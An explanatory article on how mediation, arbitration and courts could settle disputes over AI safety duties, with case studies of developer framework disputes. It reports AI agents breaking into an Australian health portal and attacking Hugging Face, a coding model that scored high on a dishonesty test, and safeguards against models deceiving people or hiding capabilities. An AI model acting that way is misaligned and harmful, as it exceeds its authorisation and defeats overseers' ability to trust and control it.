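# Mediation and arbitration of disputes over AI safety obligations

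## Disputes over AI safety duties and the ways a third party can settle them

Mediation and arbitration are long-established ways of settling disputes through a third party. A mediator helps the two sides reach their own agreement, while an arbitrator hears them and gives a ruling they agreed in advance to obey. Companies use both in disputes over construction, shipping and employment, and states have used both over borders, fisheries and trade. Their use for AI safety is so far mostly a proposal. Governments and companies have taken on a growing number of duties meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, but as of December 2026 no court, tribunal or treaty body exists specifically to decide whether someone has broken one.

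Most AI safety duties fall on developers, the companies that train or release advanced AI models. Statutes impose some of these duties, and developers set others for themselves in safety frameworks, which are published rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. For example, a framework may commit a developer to restricting access to a model once tests show it can give real help with a cyberattack. States also owe each other duties under agreements they have made about AI, but these are fewer and much vaguer. A third party that hears a claim of breach has to decide whether the breach occurred and what should follow. Which third party is suitable depends on who is in the dispute and what it is about.

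### Who is on each side

Suppose two states agree to tell each other about serious AI incidents, and one of them keeps quiet about an incident on its territory. The other state can protest or retaliate. Because no court has automatic authority over both states, it can bring the dispute to a third party only if both have accepted that body.

A state that accuses a developer usually starts from a stronger position, because it wrote the law, its officials can demand documents, and its own courts can order payment. It loses much of that advantage when the developer is based abroad. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into an Australian government data portal, according to *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report published in The Straits Times. A government in Australia's position that wanted a ruling against an American company could go to its own courts,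 but it would then have to enforce the judgment abroad. It could instead raise the matter with the US government, which would turn a complaint about a company into a dispute between states. Developers can also be the complainants, for example when they challenge a fine.

Private parties have the weakest legal basis for bringing a dispute. A customer may have a contract with the developer, a union may have a collective agreement, and a rival may be able to invoke unfair competition law. A campaign group that believes a developer ignored its own safety framework often has only a document on a website, addressed to nobody in particular, and in most legal systems such a document does not by itself give the group a right to sue. Such claimants must find a body that is willing and able to hear them before the developer's conduct can be examined.

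### Meaning, fact and adequacy

Disputes also differ in whether the parties disagree about what a rule means, what happened, or whether a safeguard was adequate. For example, a developer's framework might promise strong protection against theft for any model with dangerous cyber capabilities, and an intruder might then copy part of such a model. The developer could argue that its promise covered criminals but not a foreign intelligence service, which is a dispute about the rule's meaning. It could deny that the intruder took anything usable, which is a dispute about the facts. Or it could concede both points and argue that its security was as good as anyone could reasonably ask, which leaves only the adequacy of the safeguard in dispute.

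Lawyers routinely settle disputes over what a text means by looking at its wording and what its drafters intended. Settling a dispute over facts requires access to logs, models and staff, and people who can interpret what they find. In disputes between states, those facts may include intent. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited in the Straits Times report, thought it unclear how the American and Chinese governments would assure each other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into either country's sensitive infrastructure. Investigators might confirm from a log that the agents were there and still be unable to rule out that someone had sent them.

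Disputes over whether a safeguard is adequate are the hardest of these to refer to a third party. They raise a technical question about how often the safeguard fails and against whom, but also a question about how much risk the public should bear, which measurement cannot answer. An engineer has no special authority on the second question, and an arbitrator chosen by two private parties has perhaps even less. If a rule sets a number, such as a maximum failure rate on a specified test, adequacy becomes a question of fact and is much easier to refer, but few AI safety rules currently do this.

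### Five procedures

Mediation leaves the decision with the parties. They choose the mediator together or ask an institution to name one. The mediator meets them jointly and separately, carries offers between them and sometimes suggests terms, which are not binding. If the parties sign a settlement, it binds them as a contract. Under the UN's Singapore Convention on Mediation (2018), courts in member states can also enforce cross-border commercial settlements directly. Because either side can leave before signing, mediation is easy to enter, but the mediator has little power over a party that gains from delay.

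Expert determination suits narrow technical questions, such as whether a model passed a certain test. The parties agree in their contract that a particular laboratory, or a person appointed by a professional body, will decide the question if they disagree. The expert can investigate independently and often holds no hearing. The contract determines whether the decision is binding, and contracts commonly make it final except in cases of fraud or obvious error. If the loser ignores the decision, the winner generally has to sue for breach of contract, because the expert's power comes only from the contract.

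In arbitration, the parties choose who decides their dispute. Commonly, each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third to preside. If a side refuses to name anyone, an institution specified in the agreement names one for it. The tribunal hears evidence and argument, then issues an award that binds both sides because they agreed to arbitrate. Neither side can normally appeal merely because the arbitrators got the facts wrong. Under the New York Convention of 1958, which most of the world's states have joined, national courts must enforce a foreign award unless they find one of a few defects, such as an invalid agreement to arbitrate, a party that had no chance to present its case, or a conflict with the enforcing country's public policy. No treaty of comparable reach covers court judgments, so arbitration has a considerable advantage for claims against a developer with assets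 in many countries. States can also arbitrate against each other, under a treaty or a special agreement, but a state that wins will find it much harder to seize the loser's property.

A national court takes its power from the law of the state. The state appoints the judges or provides for their election, so the litigants do not choose them. If the court has jurisdiction, it can hear a case without the defendant's agreement, and its judgment is binding, subject to appeal. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, also gives binding judgments, but it can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction through a treaty clause, a general declaration or an agreement about that one case. A company cannot be a party to a case there.

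Review by a treaty body is the least like a trial. A treaty council consists of the member states, represented by their officials, so the accused state's allies and rivals both have a say in the outcome. A compliance committee is usually smaller, and the member states elect it. Its members sometimes serve as individual experts, and it usually offers help before anyone discusses sanctions. The treaty determines what either body can do. Some councils can suspend a member's rights or report the member to the UN Security Council, whereas many committees can only make recommendations.

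Auditors, who appear in several of the instruments below, have a more limited task. They check a developer's claims and practices and report what they find, but they do not rule on whether the developer has broken a duty. An audit does not take away any legal rights from a developer that disagrees with it, though the report can still be the best evidence for whoever decides the dispute.

### Why consent matters

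Only a national court can ordinarily hear a case against a party that never agreed to its involvement. The other procedures require consent, the agreement that gives a tribunal its power over a party. Parties are more likely to consent before a dispute arises, when neither knows which of them will be accused and both may see a benefit in having a tribunal ready. Once a dispute has begun, the accused has good reason to refuse. A dispute clause in a contract or treaty is therefore important because it secures the parties' consent in advance.

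Consent also limits what a tribunal may do. If a developer and a customer agree to arbitrate disputes over data security, a tribunal that also condemns the developer's testing for biological risks has exceeded its mandate, and a court may decline to enforce that part of the award. Someone who is not a party to the agreement normally cannot use it either. The campaign group with its website document cannot join an arbitration between the developer and a customer, even if its complaint is well founded, unless the developer has offered to arbitrate in terms wide enough to include the group.

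For a related reason, developers are not parties to treaties, which are agreements between states (international organisations can also make them) and bind those that join. A developer has no vote on the text and no seat on the council, and its obligations come from the national law that a member state passes to carry out the treaty. So when one state complains to another about a developer's training run, the legal question is usually whether the second state kept its promises, for instance by passing a law and enforcing it. International law does not ordinarily treat the acts of a private company as the acts of its government. The second state could therefore win the case even if the developer had behaved badly, or lose it when the developer had broken no national law.

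States can open a treaty's procedures to companies. In investor-state arbitration, for example, a foreign company claims compensation from a state under an investment treaty that the company never signed. The state has already consented in the treaty, and the company consents by bringing the claim. But this arrangement protects the company and imposes few duties on it. To bind an AI developer to a similar tribunal, states would need the developer's consent through a contract or licence, or a national law that put it under the tribunal's authority.

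### The instruments at the end of 2026

Existing instruments give neutral third parties a fairly small role compared with these procedures. Public authorities and courts decide whether someone has breached a statutory duty, but usually nobody has the job of deciding this when the duty rests on a promise or a political understanding.

| Instrument | Duty | Who decides on a breach | Role for a neutral third party |
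|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | European Commission, through its AI Office, subject to the EU's Court of Justice | Independent experts can alert the Commission to risks, and the Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a model |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report critical safety incidents | A court, in a case that the state attorney general brings | None in settling disputes; developers must disclose how far they use outside evaluators |
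| New York's RAISE Act, effective 1 January 2027 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report safety incidents | A court, in a case that the state attorney general brings | None in settling disputes |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended to cover AI | Employers must not use AI in ways that discriminate in employment decisions, and must tell workers when they use it for such decisions | The state's Human Rights Commission or a court | The state's Department of Human Rights offers voluntary mediation |
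| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies promise four layers of controls and audits | No outside body; a committee of each company's board sees that problems are fixed | An external auditor or evaluator checks the controls but gives no ruling |
| Council of Europe AI convention | States must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | The states in dispute, by means they agree on | The Conference of the Parties can help them settle; they may also agree on a mediator or tribunal |
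| US-China agreement of September 2026 | Hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents | Nobody | None announced |
| US-China understanding of November 2026 | Keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Nobody | None announced |

The Illinois entry is an employment law that places a duty on employers that use AI, whether or not they developed it. The table includes it partly because it shows how mediation can work within a public system. A worker and an employer can try to settle with the Department's help, and if they fail, the worker can still pursue the legal claim. The EU, California and New York laws leave more to the enforcing authority. The outside experts in the EU scheme advise the Commission but do not decide disputes between it and the developer.

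### The White House Accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page Accord on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The first of the four layers of oversight is a set of internal company controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. These controls focus particularly on cyber, biological and chemical risks and on models that break into other systems. In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls operate. In the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them. In the fourth, an independent committee of the board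 receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they reveal.

None of these people decides a dispute. The auditor determines, as a question of fact, whether the controls work as intended, but the Accord largely leaves it to the company to judge whether what it intended is adequate. The standard is also unsettled because, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*, the Accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards and best practices. Until they do, two auditors could examine similar controls at two companies and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

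The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and, as Kumari reports, "almost like a constitution", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Neither Mascellino nor Kumari describes a procedure for finding a signatory in breach or any consequence of a breach. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, which would have to name someone to decide whether they had been breached. For now, a person who thinks a signatory has breached the Accord can complain publicly or look for another law that the same conduct violates.

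### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe can also join. The convention places duties on the states that join it, which must also address the risks that private companies create, either by applying the convention's obligations to those companies or by other suitable measures. States do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence altogether. It therefore does not cover much of what governments fear from one another's AI programmes.

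Article 29 requires states that disagree about the interpretation or application of the convention to seek a settlement by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, including through the Conference of the Parties, the convention's meeting of member states. Another article requires the Conference to facilitate friendly settlement where necessary. Peaceful means include mediation and arbitration, though the Council of Europe's older Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) is more explicit and lists an arbitral tribunal and the International Court of Justice among the options. Under both treaties, the states concerned must agree before any of these procedures can be used, and an injured company or citizen cannot bring a complaint through them.

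### The US-China talks

The United States and China, which have the leading AI industries, have less than this. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, they agreed to hold a governmental dialogue on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The plans announced after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September were more definite. A White House fact sheet, which Berkowitz (2026) describes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about incidents. China's account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), includes both the dialogue and the channel.

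The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording and that all parties could continue discussing the matter, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The name matters little, but it is the one point on which the two governments' separate published descriptions of their agreement visibly differ, and there is no neutral party to decide which is right.

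Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI at their third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke to CNBC the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing two different rules. The first is that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A system that picked out a single target with nobody watching would breach the first rule but might comply with the second.

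Ordinarily one would settle this by reading the text, but there is no text. The understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA, the US-funded broadcaster. In the Chinese report of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the report does not mention military decisions. Spoken undertakings can bind states. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's world court, held Norway to an oral assurance by its foreign minister about Greenland. But that minister had at least recorded his own words, while the public record for Shenzhen consists of one side's recollection in a television interview. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance,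 as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out, or what level of human participation would be enough.

The two governments are unlikely to agree soon to let a third party fill these gaps. VOA reports that Trump has declared the United States opposed to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP before the summit that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The understandings depend on relations between the two countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), published the day after the summit, reports that new American curbs on AI chips were already straining those relations.

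The incident channel was not yet operational in mid-November, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. In September, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng had discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious incidents, but communication still ran largely through direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said before Shenzhen that the two sides would use the talks there to work out how to warn each other of safety problems. Xinhua's report of the meeting mentions strengthening communication but does not announce that the channel has opened. As Berkowitz observed at the time, the September agreement also left it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Even if the channel worked, a government that asked whether an intrusion was deliberate would get its answer from the government it suspected.

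## Disputes that have arisen and who decided them

No state is known to have taken another before a third party over an AI safety duty, so the recorded disputes all involve at least one developer. Campaigners have accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of breaching their own safety frameworks, and Anthropic of weakening its own. Governments have clashed with OpenAI and Anthropic over an intrusion, a restriction on foreign users and the terms of military use.

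Several of the campaigners' accusations come from The Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies. Gallagher presents four of them on the group's behalf in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She writes that all four developers had promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to adhere to their frameworks, but each still wrote its own standard and judged its own compliance. Her account is the accuser's, and in the xAI case it differs from what the company wrote.

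### OpenAI and the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades models by how dangerous their capabilities are and requires special safeguards for those graded High or Critical. California's SB 53 has made the framework binding since January 2026 and also forbids misleading statements about compliance. On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time treated a launch as High in cybersecurity. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the framework requires safeguards at that grade against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities.

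The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards. OpenAI did have measures against customers who might use the model for hacking, including identity checks for frequent users of its riskiest functions and a system that monitors conversations. But the missing safeguards were meant for the damage a model can do inside the company that built it, where no customer is involved.

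OpenAI had anticipated the charge in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. It wrote that it had recently realised the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could seem to require these safeguards for any internal use of a model graded High in cybersecurity. It said it intended to require them only when that capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. It promised to make this more explicit in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that the company's internal experts agreed.

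Even on OpenAI's reading, the safeguards were unnecessary only if the model lacked long-range autonomy, and OpenAI conceded that it had no robust way to measure this. The evidence in its report is mixed. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, the model kept up long operations in a way that the company thought suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that it was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the security company Irregular found that it solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI had also monitored internal use for five months and saw signs that the model had little tendency to misbehave. However, the monitoring only reviewed activity after the event. OpenAI acknowledged that it would not count as an adequate safeguard against the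 internal risks, so its defence depended on the safeguards not being required.

OpenAI made that decision itself. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the model, but the company's leadership can override the group. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to remove that power and to make OpenAI's thresholds measurable and externally enforceable. The office of California's attorney general could seek a fine, but it would not confirm or deny to Nolan that it was investigating.

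The meaning of the February wording is still unsettled. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it did not look ambiguous to him, and The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it. But a framework that a company writes alone and a state enforces is not a contract, so OpenAI could argue that this principle does not apply.

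A second dispute over the same framework followed in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Critics argued that an internally deployed model had reached Critical in cybersecurity, a grade at which OpenAI must have stronger safeguards in place before development can continue. Calvin told Fortune, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), that the model appeared to meet the definition, and the founder of The Midas Project thought a plain reading supported him. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical grade for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, and in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) it named Astra its first model at that level. OpenAI again made the classification itself, and no outside body has ruled on whether the models behind the July attack had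 already reached Critical.

### Google and the updated Deep Think

Google's dispute concerned when a developer has to repeat its safety assessment. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company assesses the risks of a new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google uses its own tests to decide whether a version qualifies, and it need not repeat steps where an earlier assessment is still appropriate.

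On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems in science and engineering. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reported an "unprecedented" 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had already assessed, had scored 31.1%. *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* explained how Google had computed its scores, but critics could find no new safety results. Calvin asked publicly whether he had missed a report, and The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations.

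Google's replies are known only from secondhand accounts. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first told The Midas Project that the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google corrected its first statement to say that the framework did not technically require a new assessment, but that the company had run extra tests and would soon share them.

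A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 77.1% on the same reasoning test. Mowshowitz states that the new Deep Think was a way of running this newer model, while Gallagher says only that it appears to have been. If they are right, users had access to an unannounced model for seven days while Google relied on the assessment of its predecessor. That would badly damage Google's first explanation, but it would not by itself prove a breach, because the disputed provision requires a risk assessment, which Google may have done before launch without publishing the results.

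Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, partially defended Google while people still believed that the update ran on the old model. He argued that a model's performance depends on how much computation it uses to answer a question, so anyone who used enough of it could already get similar results from existing models. Mowshowitz objected that working out how to use the computation well is much of the difficulty, and that a company that sells the result ready-made gives everyone a more capable tool. The disagreement affects how one reads the framework, because Google wrote its rule for versions of a model, and a mode that lets the same model think for longer may or may not be a new version.

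Google alone decided that the framework did not require a reassessment. Mowshowitz reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, when later tested, had reached no new warning thresholds. That result makes it less likely that a prompt assessment would have stopped the update, but it does not settle whether Google owed one. In April Google issued version 3.1 of the framework, which introduced "material capability change assessments" to help decide whether a model version has gained significant new abilities, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

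### xAI and the 50% limit

xAI did tie itself to a number, though only after a delay. It had promised in its draft framework of February 2025 to publish an update within three months, and took six. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, made it a condition of deployment that a model have a dishonesty rate "of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a public test that compares what a model answers when asked neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie. A response counts as dishonest if the model has a consistent belief on the question and explicitly contradicts it.

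Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. AI Lab Watch, a watchdog run by Zach Stein-Perlman, pointed out the conflict. The Information, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, then reported that company documents showed a violation. xAI had published both the limit and the result, so its accusers did not need secret records.

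xAI wrote in the model card that the result posed no serious concerns, because the model was meant for coding and the company did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. It also judged the overall risk low because the model was weaker than its existing Grok 4 at tasks with dangerous uses. Earlier in the card, however, xAI acknowledged that customers could use the model for general chat. According to Gallagher, xAI's justification was that the limit did not apply to a coding model, but the card does not contain that argument or mention the limit. Gallagher adds that deception may matter more in a coding agent, which acts on a user's behalf, than in a chatbot.

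xAI itself decided to release the model, and SB 53 was not yet law. The company had not replied to AI Lab Watch's criticism by the time AI Lab Watch republished it in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. The remaining disagreement is whether a developer may exempt itself from a clear limit when it considers the danger small. The framework had no exception for coding models, so a tribunal applying the text as written would have quickly found against xAI.

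Such a ruling might have done little for safety. In the same post, AI Lab Watch argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a catastrophically misaligned model. Whether a model meets a numerical limit can also depend on details the drafters left out. Microsoft's product listing *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives another xAI model a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning on and 63% with it off, so the same model could pass or fail depending on which mode is tested.

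xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which the company wrote to comply with SB 53, kept the 50% limit. For the first half of 2026, therefore, California could have enforced it. xAI's version of 30 June 2026 no longer contains it. xAI now promises to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, and its final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". One can defend the change on the ground that no single test should decide a release, but a court would find the new promise much harder to enforce.

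### Anthropic's change of standard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised that if a model reached a specified capability, the company would put specified safeguards in place or pause. In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0, which, according to Gallagher, dropped the core commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) describes a slightly narrower change, in which Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

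The Midas Project accuses Anthropic of minimising its commitments, not of breaking one. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic had published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the scaling policy and without binding safeguards. In her account, the detailed promises were voluntary, which left California with only vague ones to enforce.

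Anthropic's defence was partly about competition. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it could not make commitments alone while rivals were "blazing ahead". Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because admitting to them could force a costly slowdown. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. But his reason bears more directly on who should decide disputes, because any company that judges its own compliance has this conflict of interest, and stricter promises make it worse.

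Anthropic decided on the change alone, and a tribunal would have had little to rule on. SB 53 allows developers to revise their frameworks. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, told Nolan that the law's low standard amounts to adopting a plan of the developer's choice, communicating honestly about it and "changing it as needed". A tribunal could judge past conduct by the policy in force at the time, but it could stop a developer from lowering its future standard only if a rule prohibited this. The scaling policy was voluntary.

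### Disputes between governments and developers

Governments have had more power than campaigners in their disputes, though not always over the right party. Australian law, like that of most countries, prohibits unauthorised access to computers. OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion in which its agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. This settled that the intrusion had happened but not who was responsible, because liability under hacking laws generally depends on what a person intended, and a company may never have intended what its agent did.

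An inquiry followed. Australian investigators can examine the portal's records, but they depend largely on an American company's logs to learn what instructions the agent had and how soon anyone at OpenAI noticed. The two sides had not agreed on a tribunal in advance, so if a claim for compensation were contested, Australia would have only its own courts or diplomacy.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, writes in Persuasion that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, which forced the company to disable both. The government was concerned about the hacking ability of Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from wide release in April, and of Fable 5, a scaled-back version of Mythos that it had released to the public. Export controls limit which goods and technology may go to foreigners, and a government can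 apply them without proving that a company broke a promise. Miotti describes no hearing before the restriction took effect.

Anthropic complied. The restriction was later lifted, but that did not establish whether it had been justified. The answer depended on whether the limits Anthropic had built into Fable 5 were enough to address the danger. A neutral expert could have tested how easily users could get around those limits, but testing could not have determined how much risk from foreign users the United States should accept.

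Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department went before independent judges. The company's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and objected to a supplier setting limits on military decisions. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human control, and that AI allowed surveillance on a scale lawmakers had not foreseen. When Anthropic refused the demand, the department designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of military work, and Anthropic sued.

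In March a federal judge in California provisionally blocked the government's measures, but in April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Both rulings concerned whether the government had treated a supplier lawfully. The judges did not have to decide whether Anthropic's two limits were the right ones, so even a final judgment could leave that question to the next contract negotiation.

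### What the disputes turned on

| Dispute | Main question | Who has decided | Neutral decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Meaning of the framework, then fact (whether the model had long-range autonomy) | OpenAI | None so far; a California court could hear a case |
| OpenAI, Critical grade | Fact: what the models could do | OpenAI | None so far; a California court could hear a case |
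| Google, Deep Think | Meaning of "material increase", and fact (which model it ran on) | Google | None so far |
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 | Adequacy: whether the risk was low enough to disregard the limit | xAI | None |
| Anthropic, scaling policy | None of the three; the standard changed | Anthropic | None |
| Australia and OpenAI | Meaning: how far the law makes a developer answerable for its agent | Nobody finally; an inquiry followed | None that both sides had accepted in advance |
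| United States and Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos | Adequacy of the limits on the models | US government | None known |
| Defence department and Anthropic | Adequacy of limits on military use; in court, legality of the government's measures | Federal courts, provisionally | Yes, but only on legality |

The classification is rough, because the accused company can switch between kinds of question. OpenAI first disputed what its framework meant and then relied on a factual claim about its model. The kind of question affects which procedure would have helped. If Google had agreed in advance to expert determination, an engineer with access to its systems could probably have found out within days which model Deep Think was running on. The same engineer would have had much more trouble assessing the long-range autonomy of OpenAI's model, since OpenAI itself had no good test for it. In the xAI case,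 the engineer would have had nothing to find, because the facts were public.

All four developers also revised the disputed text afterwards or promised to. This may be innocent, since companies should be expected to change their rules as they learn more about their models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, for example, lists four versions of its framework in less than two years. But OpenAI and Google moved towards clearer wording, while xAI replaced a number with a judgment and Anthropic loosened a promise. Anyone who rules on such a dispute months later will need to know which version was in force on the day of the release.

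## The case for arbitrating developers' safety commitments

In most of the disputes above, the developer judged its own conduct because no outsider had the right to take the question to anyone else. Arbitration could give an outsider that right without new legislation. A developer that has published a safety framework would sign a contract with an outside organisation, promising to follow the framework and agreeing that arbitrators will decide any claim that it has not. The framework's wording could stay the same, but violating it would be a breach of contract, and the organisation could bring a claim.

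Arbitrating safety commitments made by contract has advantages over relying on a statute. Only the state attorney general can sue under California's SB 53, whereas a contract can give the right to bring a claim to anyone the parties choose. An arbitration award is easier to enforce abroad than a court judgment. The parties can pick arbitrators who understand how developers test models, and a private hearing can protect trade secrets. Because the developer decides what to promise, it has little basis to complain later that an ill-informed regulator imposed the rule.

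Nobody appears to have published an arbitration clause for an AI safety framework. JAMS, an American arbitration provider, issued rules in 2024 for disputes involving AI systems, but it designed them for ordinary commercial contracts. The case for arbitrating safety commitments therefore has to rest on examples from other industries, mainly clothing and sport.

### From a promise to an award

Suppose a developer signs a contract with a non-profit research group, promising not to release any model with dangerous hacking abilities until an outside laboratory has confirmed that specified safeguards work. English and American courts generally do not treat a promise as a contract if the other side gives nothing in return, so the group might agree to share some costs or to keep what it learns confidential. The contract's arbitration clause names a set of procedural rules, an institution to administer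 the case and a seat, which is the place whose law governs the arbitration and whose courts can annul the award.

A year later the developer releases a model, and the group believes that the laboratory never finished its tests. Because the group signed the contract, it may bring a claim. It sends the developer a notice that identifies the promise it believes was broken, the facts and the order it wants. Each side names an arbitrator, perhaps a security engineer and a contract lawyer, and a third, experienced arbitrator presides. The tribunal can order the developer to produce its test records and its correspondence with the laboratory. If the developer refuses, the tribunal cannot punish it as a court could, but it can infer that the missing documents would have hurt the developer's case.

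If the group wins, the tribunal must choose a remedy. Damages for breach of contract normally compensate the claimant's loss, and the group has lost nothing. The contract therefore needs to list other remedies, such as suspending the release until the tests are complete or paying a fixed sum into a safety fund. The sum cannot be arbitrary, because courts in many common-law countries refuse to enforce a payment they regard as a penalty.

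The New York Convention requires a court in a member state to send the parties to arbitration if one of them sues despite a valid clause. If the developer later ignores the award, the group can seek enforcement under the Convention in a court wherever the developer has assets, and the judge does not rehear the case. Besides the defects described earlier, the developer can resist by proving that the arbitrators went beyond what the parties had referred to them, that the tribunal was not formed as the parties had agreed, or that a court at the seat has annulled the award. The judge can also refuse enforcement if local law does not allow arbitration of that kind of dispute.

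The Convention is less well suited to this contract than to a sale of goods. Member states may restrict it to disputes that their own law treats as commercial, as the United States and China have done, and a company's safety promise to a charity may not qualify. An American court would also normally treat an award between two American parties as domestic unless their relationship had a reasonable link with another country, though the Federal Arbitration Act allows similarly narrow grounds for challenging a domestic award. The Convention covers non-monetary awards, but a court can seize a bank balance much more easily than it can supervise the withdrawal of a model.

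### The Bangladesh Accord

The closest precedent is the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), an agreement between clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. They agreed on it within three weeks of the collapse of the Rana Plaza garment factory in Dhaka, which killed over 1,100 people on 24 April 2013. Over 200 companies eventually signed it.

The brands mostly bought from factories they didn't own, so they promised to use their power as customers. Each brand had to require its suppliers to accept inspections and carry out repairs by fixed dates, and had to negotiate commercial terms that made the repairs affordable. An independent safety inspector decided what each factory needed to fix, and the committee that ran the Accord could not interfere without clear evidence of incompetence or wrongdoing. By the time a dispute reached arbitrators,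 the inspector had largely settled what a safe factory required, so the arbitrators could concentrate on whether the brand had insisted on the repairs in time.

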